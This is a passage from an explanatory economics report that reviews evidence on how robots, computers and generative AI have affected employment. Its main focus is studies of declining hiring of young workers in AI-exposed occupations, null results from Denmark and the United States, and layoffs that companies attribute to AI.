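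These averages make it hard to believe that robots caused mass unemployment anywhere, but they don't measure a single effect. They combine job growth at firms that bought robots with job losses in towns where the robots were installed, and many of the estimates rely on the same robot counts. I think the evidence fits a small national job loss in the United States, roughly none in Germany, and heavier losses in factory towns in both countries.

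### Computers and middle-wage work

Computers spread much more widely than robots and affected different people. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as a set of rules. Bookkeeping, filing and much repetitive factory work are routine in this sense, while managing people, designing a bridge and cleaning a hotel room are not. Routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale, so computers tended to reduce middle-paid work while better-paid and worse-paid work grew. Robohub's *estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, a summary of Graetz and Michaels's work, reports that computers hurt middle-skilled workers most, while robots mainly hurt the low-skilled.

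Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from about 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012, according to Autor. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found a similar shift in 16 European countries between 1993 and 2010, when the share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by about 9 percentage points and the shares in higher-paid and lower-paid occupations rose.

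The four groups' share of American jobs fell, but their number of workers rose from roughly 59 million in 1979 to 66 million in 2012, as total employment grew from about 99 million to about 142 million. Factory jobs disappeared in large numbers, but growth in office and sales work made up for them, and most of the growth in employment was in other occupations. Autor and Salomons cite a European study by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, which similarly found that technology replacing routine work had reduced middle-skilled employment, but that extra demand for goods and local services had created more than enough jobs to compensate.

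The decline in routine jobs was gradual over the decades but uneven from year to year. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that 88 per cent of the loss of these jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s occurred within a year of a recession. Many people who might once have had a clerical or factory job took lower-paid service work instead.

Economists still disagree about how much of this computers caused, because imports and offshoring removed many of the same jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effect of computing equipment on local employment or wages. Dauth and colleagues found that employment in Germany grew more slowly in regions whose industries invested more in such equipment, but they included that measure only to isolate the effect of robots.

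### The forecast that 47 per cent of jobs were at risk

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, which they defined as a probability above 70 per cent. They asked a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine features of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or negotiation it needs, and applied the model to 702 occupations. They thought the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but did not try to estimate how many would be.

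Later researchers got much lower figures by looking at what individual workers do. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of adults about their own tasks and put 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne's model had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but about three-quarters of the clerks in the survey did some teamwork or had face-to-face contact in their jobs. Two years later, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini of the OECD put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk across 32 countries. These lower figures mainly show how much tasks differ among people with the same job title. They too rest on the judgements collected in Oxford, so they are not independent evidence about what machines can do.

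The three figures estimate how many jobs could be automated, not how many people will be unemployed. Firms may not automate every job they could, and Acemoglu and Restrepo object that such estimates don't account for how other industries and occupations will respond.

American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023. Bank tellers, whom Frey and Osborne had given a 98 per cent risk of automation, fell from over 500,000 to about 350,000. Heavy-truck drivers, rated at 79 per cent, rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million. The growth in jobs doesn't refute an estimate of what machines could do, but Frey and Osborne were clearly too optimistic about how soon trucks would drive themselves. They also expected creative and social skills to protect people from automation, and gave marketing managers a risk of less than 2 per cent. Yet language models could draft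 advertisements before robots could clean hotel rooms, and Manning and Aguirre's figures put marketing managers about level with secretaries in AI exposure.

### From robots to AI

The history of robots and computers is good evidence that automation need not reduce total employment, but both did a limited range of tasks. Industrial robots were also still uncommon in the late 2000s, when the United States had about 1.4 per thousand workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that employment and wages may respond differently once robots are widespread. That caution applies even more to software that can do many kinds of office work.

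In Germany, the factory jobs lost to robots were offset by new jobs in business services, where robots replaced few people. AI can write computer code and prepare accounts, so it may take over work in those services. But business services are sold to almost everyone, and making them cheaper could create jobs in the industries that buy them. Autor and Salomons found that productivity growth in telecommunications, wholesale trade and finance created many jobs among their customers. We cannot tell from past data which effect of AI will be larger, because no earlier machine did so much of the work in both the supplying and the buying industries.

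The speed of a change in employment may matter as much as its range. The share of Americans in the four middle-paid groups fell by 14 percentage points in 33 years, or about 0.4 points a year. If those groups make up 60 per cent of workers and a career lasts 40 years, about 1.5 per cent of the whole workforce retires from them each year. Employers could therefore have made this change by hiring fewer young people, without dismissing anyone. If AI caused the same shift in five years, the share would fall by 2.8 points a year, and retirements would not cover the fall even if employers stopped hiring for these jobs completely.

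## Evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of young workers

Many German firms kept their workers when they installed robots, but hired fewer young people. Something similar has happened in the United States since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. That figure alone doesn't show whether AI is responsible, since young people suffer whenever hiring is slow. Economists therefore compare young people in occupations where AI can do a lot of the work with young people in other occupations.

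### How researchers score AI exposure

An AI exposure score starts from a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually taken from O*NET, an American government database. One kind of score is based on what AI could do. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks. A task counts fully if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so (Meng and Chen, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Suppose a clerk has ten equally important tasks. If the model could speed up three that much alone and four more with extra software, the score is (3 + 2) / 10, or 50 per cent.

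Another kind of score uses records of what people do with AI. The AI company Anthropic matches conversations with its model, Claude, to the same list of tasks. It labels a use as automation if the person hands the task over to Claude, and as augmentation if the person works on it with Claude. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined these records with the ratings. Their score includes a task only if it is rated feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automation counts fully and augmentation counts half. If people hand over two of the clerk's seven feasible tasks to Claude and get help with two more, the score is (2 + 1) / 10, or 30 per cent. Because this score relies on the ratings, it is not an independent check on them.

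The ratings describe GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the usage records cover only one company's customers. Neither score measures how many jobs employers have cut.

### The Canaries study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, a large American payroll company that also helps fund their research centre. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The economists divide occupations into five groups by the GPT-4 ratings and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three.

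They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. The headline figure compares the two:

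0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, a gap of 19 per cent

Suppose there were 1,000 of these young workers in November 2022, about 570 in the more exposed occupations and 430 in the others. By June 2026 there would be about 507 and 473, so the total would have fallen by only 2 per cent. If the more exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, they would now employ 627 young workers, and 507 is 19 per cent fewer. The gap of 120 consists of the 63 jobs lost since November 2022 and the 57 that growth at that rate would have added.

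The gap can also count one person twice. A graduate who takes a job in a care home because nobody will hire her as a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. The 19 per cent therefore measures how far employment in the two groups has diverged, and would overstate the number of young people left without work.

Earlier versions of the study used a different method and gave smaller figures. The first headline figure was 13 per cent, and the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised it to 16 per cent. Both came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so if a firm stopped all hiring because of poor sales, that did not count as an effect of exposure. The 19 per cent figure is not adjusted in this way. By the newer method, the gap widened from 15 per cent in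 July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later.

Although the simple gap has grown, the stricter method now gives weaker evidence of a gap within firms. Since the first version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and have filled in missing occupations. When they apply the original sample rules to the new data, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrinks by more than half, to about 5 per cent, and could easily be due to chance. The estimated decline in the next fifth is still about 12 per cent.

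### Hiring, substitution and pay

The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs and firms have hired at a lower rate. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. Hiring rates in the two groups of occupations diverged. Most of the people affected were therefore never hired, so they are not displaced workers in the usual sense, and many have not worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefit.

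Employment of the young has fallen most where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their total use of Claude and by the shares of conversations that involved automation (handing a task over) and augmentation (using AI as an assistant). Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 where the automation share was one standard deviation higher, about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and hardly different for those over 50. A higher augmentation share made no clear difference for the young, but was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. This contrast is their most direct evidence that AI is responsible, because it is hard to see why high interest rates would not also affect occupations in which people use AI as an assistant. However, the comparison does not adjust for how many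 graduates each occupation employs, which matters a good deal.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A trainee accountant has plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. They found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while older workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern among young workers fades once they control for the share of graduates, so it may only reflect that these jobs need a degree.

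Pay has barely moved. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relation to their jobs' exposure to AI, and pay differences among people who stayed in their jobs are small. The payroll data cover only base salary, so cuts in bonuses or share awards would not show up. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall until everybody has work. Employers seem instead to have kept salaries the same and hired fewer people, perhaps because they dislike cutting advertised pay.

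### Whether other American data agree

ADP's payroll data overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, and its occupations are more exposed to AI than the national average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in the survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance.

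The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed occupations. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Young people may also have found work at smaller or newer firms that are missing from the sample. The 19 per cent figure is good evidence about the firms in the sample, but it probably exaggerates the gap in the whole economy.

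The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, also gives a milder picture. Meng and Chen found that from July 2025 to September 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was almost the same as in 2022, but had fallen about 12 per cent relative to young people in other jobs and to older workers. When they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the gap shrank to 2 per cent, which could be due to chance.

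Government records based on employers' reports show a clearer decline. In a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) studied workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. Their employment fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth of industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and was stable in less exposed industries. The pattern holds across most sectors. However, the records do not identify occupations, so a cleaner at a software company counts as exposed, while a billing clerk at a building firm may not.

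Tucker also found that the rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate means fewer hires when fewer young people are employed. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 300 a year. If it later employs 880 and hires 264, the rate is still 30 per cent, but it hires 36 fewer young people a year.

The timing is harder to explain. In Tucker's data, hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few firms can have reorganised their work around it. Some may have held back because of what they expected AI to do. But *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that the Stanford economists' own note on timing found no statistically visible decline within firms in the payroll data until 2024.

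### Firms that adopt AI, and evidence from Europe

Exposure scores cannot show whether a given employer uses AI. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger tried to identify employers that do in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). According to AI World's summary, they used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for "AI integrators", people who build AI into its operations. From the first quarter of 2023, adopters' hiring of junior staff slowed sharply while their senior employment kept growing. The effect was largest for people with middling educational backgrounds.

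This evidence is closer to the decision that matters, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that advertises for AI integrators may be hiring fewer juniors because it is reorganising for other reasons, or because it hired too many in 2021. Adoption also does not always reduce junior hiring. Meng and Chen cite a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers, and Danish researchers have found no decline for early-career workers tied to adoption.

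In France, permanent hires of young people have dropped more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with most tasks, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs. But fewer permanent contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

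If a firm with 100 staff goes from losing and hiring 20 people a year to losing and hiring 14, it stays the same size. Its existing staff are more secure, but six people a year who would once have joined have to look elsewhere, and total employment figures would not show this. The French pattern does not by itself point to AI, however, because hiring and departures tend to fall together in any weak labour market. Workers who see few vacancies stay in their jobs, which leaves their employers with fewer places to fill.

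Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports a similar split by age in Sweden, where young people were finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rose. However, it attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. That explanation works less well for computer programming, because weaker demand should have reduced the industry's value added as well as its employment. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), of the French statistical institute INSEE, note that employment in the industry has started to fall in both France and the United States although its value added is rising, and that the adjustment has mainly affected young entrants.

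### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in the summary they published with the August revision. More exposed occupations differ from the rest in many other ways, such as employing more graduates and being easier to do from home. The table gives the decline in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for some of these differences. It covers firms that were in the data throughout 2018 to 2026.

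| Adjusted for | Relative decline (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Higher interest rates may explain part of the relative decline. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office jobs. Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

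**The end of the pandemic boom.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic because their workers could stay at home. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and ChatGPT cannot have caused them because they were over by its release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a correction should have stopped there, but the decline went on for more than three years. Overhiring by technology firms cannot be the whole explanation either, because leaving out those firms, or all computer occupations, changes the results little. Still, the decline began two years before ChatGPT, so its original cause may have continued after the release.

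**Education** is the most damaging of the rival explanations, since allowing for the share of graduates halves the estimate from 18 points to 9 and leaves it only marginally significant. Disrupted schooling in the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the codified knowledge that degrees teach, and they treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also find that exposed occupations with few graduates lost young workers, which problems at universities can hardly explain. The matter is hard to settle with these data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, which leaves few exposed and unexposed jobs with similar shares of graduates to compare.

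Remote work may also reduce junior hiring, because juniors learn from colleagues nearby and a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappeared once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data and got the opposite result, with a stronger link to AI and none of the expected link to remote work. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and defined juniors by role instead of age. Until someone explains why the two sets of data disagree, remote work remains a serious possible cause of the decline in junior hiring.

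**A general shortage of openings.** One article in *Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, points out that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Another suggests that weak hiring across the economy may be the main cause. Weak hiring could also produce the gap between more and less exposed occupations. Many exposed jobs need a degree, so people first enter them at 22 or later, and the number of young workers in them falls quickly when hiring slows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among people aged 18 to 21, which suggests that late entry does not fully explain it.

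Past recessions offer another test of this last explanation. Meng and Chen looked at how the industries now most exposed to AI fared around 2001 and 2008–2009, when language models could not have been the cause. The table converts their results into percentage changes in employment.

| | 2001 episode | 2008–2009 episode | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
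| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative change for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row takes the gap in employment change between exposed and other industries among young workers and subtracts the same gap among older workers. The result is about as large in the two earlier downturns as in recent years, so young people in exposed industries can fall this far behind without AI. Recent years differ in that older workers' employment grew in both kinds of industry, whereas it fell in both during the earlier downturns. The recent relative decline among young workers is also well outside the usual range for periods without a recession between 2004 and 2019. But when Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores at random among industries within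 the same broad sector, about 12 per cent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. The decline among young people in these sectors is unusual outside a recession, but it is less certain that it followed the industries' exposure to AI.

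## Studies that find no employment effect of AI, and what they can rule out

Researchers who study the whole workforce, not just its youngest members, mostly find no clear effect of AI on employment or pay. Economists call this a null result: the estimated effect is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The more precise the measurements, the smaller the effects a null result can rule out. A survey that can detect only changes of more than 5 per cent in an occupation's employment will miss a loss of 2 per cent.

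### Danish workers who use AI

The most precise null result comes from Denmark, where researchers could observe who used AI instead of inferring it from occupations. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, in late 2023 and late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the later survey.

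People who used AI with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users whose employers did not encourage it. They had already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI cannot have caused the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' earnings changed after that date. Two years later, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. There was no clear effect even for people who used AI every day or who thought it saved them more than an hour a day.

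Employers who encouraged AI use did not hire fewer people or lose more workers than other employers. Employment of young Danes has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, much as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged AI use did not account for the fall. This seriously challenges the view that AI explains the 19 per cent gap among young Americans.

The survey also suggests why saving time has not reduced working hours. About 85 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. Where employers promoted AI, roughly 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. Some teachers who had never used AI now had to look out for homework written with it. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who had grew 12 percentage points faster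 than those of other Danish workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average for all users.

The Danish comparison cannot detect an effect that affects users and non-users equally. If every insurer stopped hiring trainees because managers expected AI to do the work soon, hiring would fall equally at firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not, and the estimated effect would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20 per cent, and that almost no non-users thought AI had affected their pay. That makes a large general effect unlikely. It is weaker evidence about trainees, who are such a small part of each occupation that total hours and earnings would hardly change if employers hired fewer of them.

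The comparison of users with non-users also covers only people who still worked in these occupations in June 2024, so it would miss a journalist who lost her job in 2023 and left the trade. The comparison of workplaces partly corrects for this. A more serious limitation is that the records end in December 2024. The Danish workers were mostly using chatbots, which answer questions and draft text, and the results may not hold for agents that can finish half a day's work unaided.

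### American unemployment

American studies use more recent data but measure employment less precisely. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 per cent whose occupations had no measured exposure. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the gap, so they can rule out very large job losses. If the most exposed tenth of American workers had all lost their jobs, unemployment in the top quarter would have risen from 3 per cent to 43 per cent. A recession like that of 2007–2009, confined to exposed occupations, would have doubled the rate to 6 per cent. They would have detected either change. But a quarter of the American workforce is roughly 40 million people, so a rise of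 1 point means 400,000 more unemployed. When Meng and Chen repeated the comparison, they estimated a rise of 0.21 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.58. At the upper end, about 230,000 more people would be unemployed.

The unemployment rate also misses people who have taken worse-paid jobs or given up looking. Because this comparison sorts people by their previous occupation, it leaves out graduates who have never had a job. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In exposed occupations, that rate was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

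Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided the problem of missing occupations by identifying people from their age and education. They used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because unemployment in this group is always nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work. They also thought 2026 might be the first year employers used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

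Graduate unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

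An average for all graduates can hide losses among those whose subjects lead to jobs exposed to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed new graduates, and their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. If these graduates made up a fifth of their year, their losses would lower employment among all graduates by only 1 percentage point, which a monthly survey could easily miss. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also finds evidence that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. Fairlie and Wu's result therefore counts against a general crisis among graduates, but it doesn't show that computer science graduates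 are doing as well as before.

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, regularly checks whether AI has changed employment across the economy. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's 14 October analysis found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment. It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. The mix is useful to track because large-scale displacement should move people from some occupations into others. Tracking it would be less useful if AI removed the same small share of jobs from every office occupation, because their relative sizes would not change.

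### Junior and senior staff in 41 countries

The junior share of a firm's workforce can fall without the firm cutting any junior jobs. If a company with 40 junior and 60 senior employees hires 11 more senior people, the junior share drops from 40 per cent to 36 per cent.

Something like this seems to have happened in many firms that adopted AI. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it advertised jobs involving generative AI, and then looked at its foreign affiliates. The affiliates make a better test than the parent firm, because the parent's decision to adopt AI is less likely to reflect an affiliate's sales or staffing problems than its own.

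The junior share of employment fell at affiliates of companies that adopted AI, relative to similar affiliates of other companies. It fell mainly because senior employment grew, and total employment may have grown slightly. AI adoption did change who worked at these firms, so this is not a null result, but it gives little support to the idea that firms are replacing junior staff with AI on a large scale. The change could still harm young people if growing firms now hire experienced staff where they would once have hired juniors. Weaker evidence suggests that the affiliates' junior employment moved away from exposed occupations while their senior employment moved towards them.

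### How much displacement the null results exclude

In November 2026, Meng and Chen asked how far employment could have fallen without existing studies detecting it. Their four-step calculation compares the largest fall consistent with the data with the fall that would follow if employers turned every hour saved by AI into job cuts.

1. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. They reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Dividing the time saved by the time spent gives about 0.36, or roughly 22 minutes saved for every hour with AI.
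2. If employers turned all the savings into job cuts, an occupation that did 10 per cent of its work with AI would need about 3.6 per cent fewer people. The figure of 0.36 is therefore the benchmark for what Meng and Chen call full conversion.
3. To compare occupations, they need to know how much each one uses AI. They assume that AI time is proportional to Anthropic's exposure score, so an occupation with twice the score spends twice the share of its time with AI.
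4. They repeat the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations, using the Current Population Survey, and find the largest relative fall in employment that lies within the margin of error. In the same units as the benchmark, it comes to 0.39.

The data cannot exclude full conversion, because 0.39 is larger than 0.36. Both figures measure how strongly employment responds to each unit of working time spent with AI, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose exposed occupations do 12 per cent of their work with AI and the others do 2 per cent, a difference of 10 points. Full conversion would then reduce employment in the exposed occupations by about 3.6 per cent relative to the others, but the survey can rule out only falls of more than about 3.9 per cent. The data are also compatible with no job losses.

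In the United States, with about 160 million people in work, saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of all hours is equivalent to the work of roughly 2.2 to 3.5 million people. The saved hours are unlikely to translate entirely into job losses, because workers can use the time for something else, as most of the Danish users did. Job losses could still exceed this range, because a company that lets software answer customers with no employee involved may need fewer staff even though no worker reports any time saved.

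Because 0.39 and 0.36 are close, the result depends a good deal on the assumptions. If AI time rose about 10 per cent more steeply with the exposure score than Meng and Chen assume, the survey would rule out full conversion. But the slope they assume may be too steep, since AI time rose only about a quarter as steeply across 22 broad groups of occupations. If that were also true of individual occupations, exposed and unexposed workers would differ much less in their use of AI, and the null result would be consistent with a response roughly four times as large. Meng and Chen don't rely on this figure, because it is imprecise and broad groups may behave differently from single occupations.

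They also assume that every occupation responds to AI time in the same way, that the people in the time-use surveys are comparable with those in the employment data, and that nothing else linked to exposure was changing employment. Displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations would inflate both this gap and the one among young workers. Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results, which weakens any conclusion that depends on a small margin.

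Other versions of the calculation lead to the same conclusion. Repeating an earlier comparison by Chandar gave an upper bound of 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35. A third version covered 686 occupations using the government's survey of employers. Its statistical error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 per cent before the data could rule out full conversion. The American studies can therefore exclude a collapse in office employment, but not yet job losses on the scale of the time that workers say they save.

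### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements are more up to date than most surveys, but much less reliable about causes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. If American employers still lay off around 9 million people a quarter, as Davis and von Wachter estimated in 2011, companies blame AI for about one layoff in 600.

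Goldman counts only announced cuts that companies attributed to AI, so it misses other ways of reducing staff, such as freezing hiring or leaving posts empty when people retire. The evidence on young workers suggests that most of the adjustment has happened in these ways. Goldman's own model, as of June 2026, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI, more than twice the monthly average of announced cuts. Employers may also avoid mentioning AI when they dismiss people. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, describes growing public opposition to AI, partly because of fears about jobs, which gives companies a reason to cite something else.

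Employers can also exaggerate AI's role. A company that overhired, or whose sales have fallen, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has called AI a convenient scapegoat and argues that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, which gives him reasons to play down the harm, but his objection is fair for the early part of Goldman's count.

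The monthly figures also vary too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 planned cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. The drop more likely reflects a few large announcements in the earlier month than a decline in AI's usefulness. Companies may also have changed their minds about which explanations will be well received.

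Some cuts are hard to classify even if the employer is honest. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has suggested that companies are diverting money from jobs to AI whether or not AI replaces the workers. Suppose a software company dismisses 200 people to pay for AI computing power. They lost their jobs because of spending on AI, even though AI isn't doing their work. A researcher looking for job losses in the occupations where AI performs the most tasks could miss them.

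### Construction jobs and the wider labour market

Spending on AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the broader trend in construction, up from 212,000 in its June edition. Jean-Baptiste Say described this mechanism, in which building the machines employs people. The 319,000 is an estimated departure from a trend, whereas the 208,000 is a count of certain layoff announcements, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net number of jobs AI has created. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off copywriters can become electricians in the meantime.

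The American labour market was weak in November 2026, but this weakness does not clearly point to AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell by a tenth of a point, to 4.0 per cent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so the average worker could buy less.

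Economists disagreed about these figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report strong because, with so few people unemployed, hardly anyone was left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it shockingly weak and saw an economy with little hiring and little firing. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas noted that output was still growing while job growth was slow, and that higher productivity was accounting for more of the growth in output. AI could be contributing to that, but so could many other things, and economists cannot separate their effects using a national total.

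### Telling no effect from too early to see

Job losses will probably lag behind the technology. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only 25.0 per cent of American workplaces used AI in the latest figures, though another 28.2 per cent expected to within six months. Employers may also wait for a recession to cut jobs. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Goldman expects little hiring and little firing through 2027, with AI displacing more people in later years. New jobs may also be slow to appear in the data, because official statistics record jobs at new firms late.

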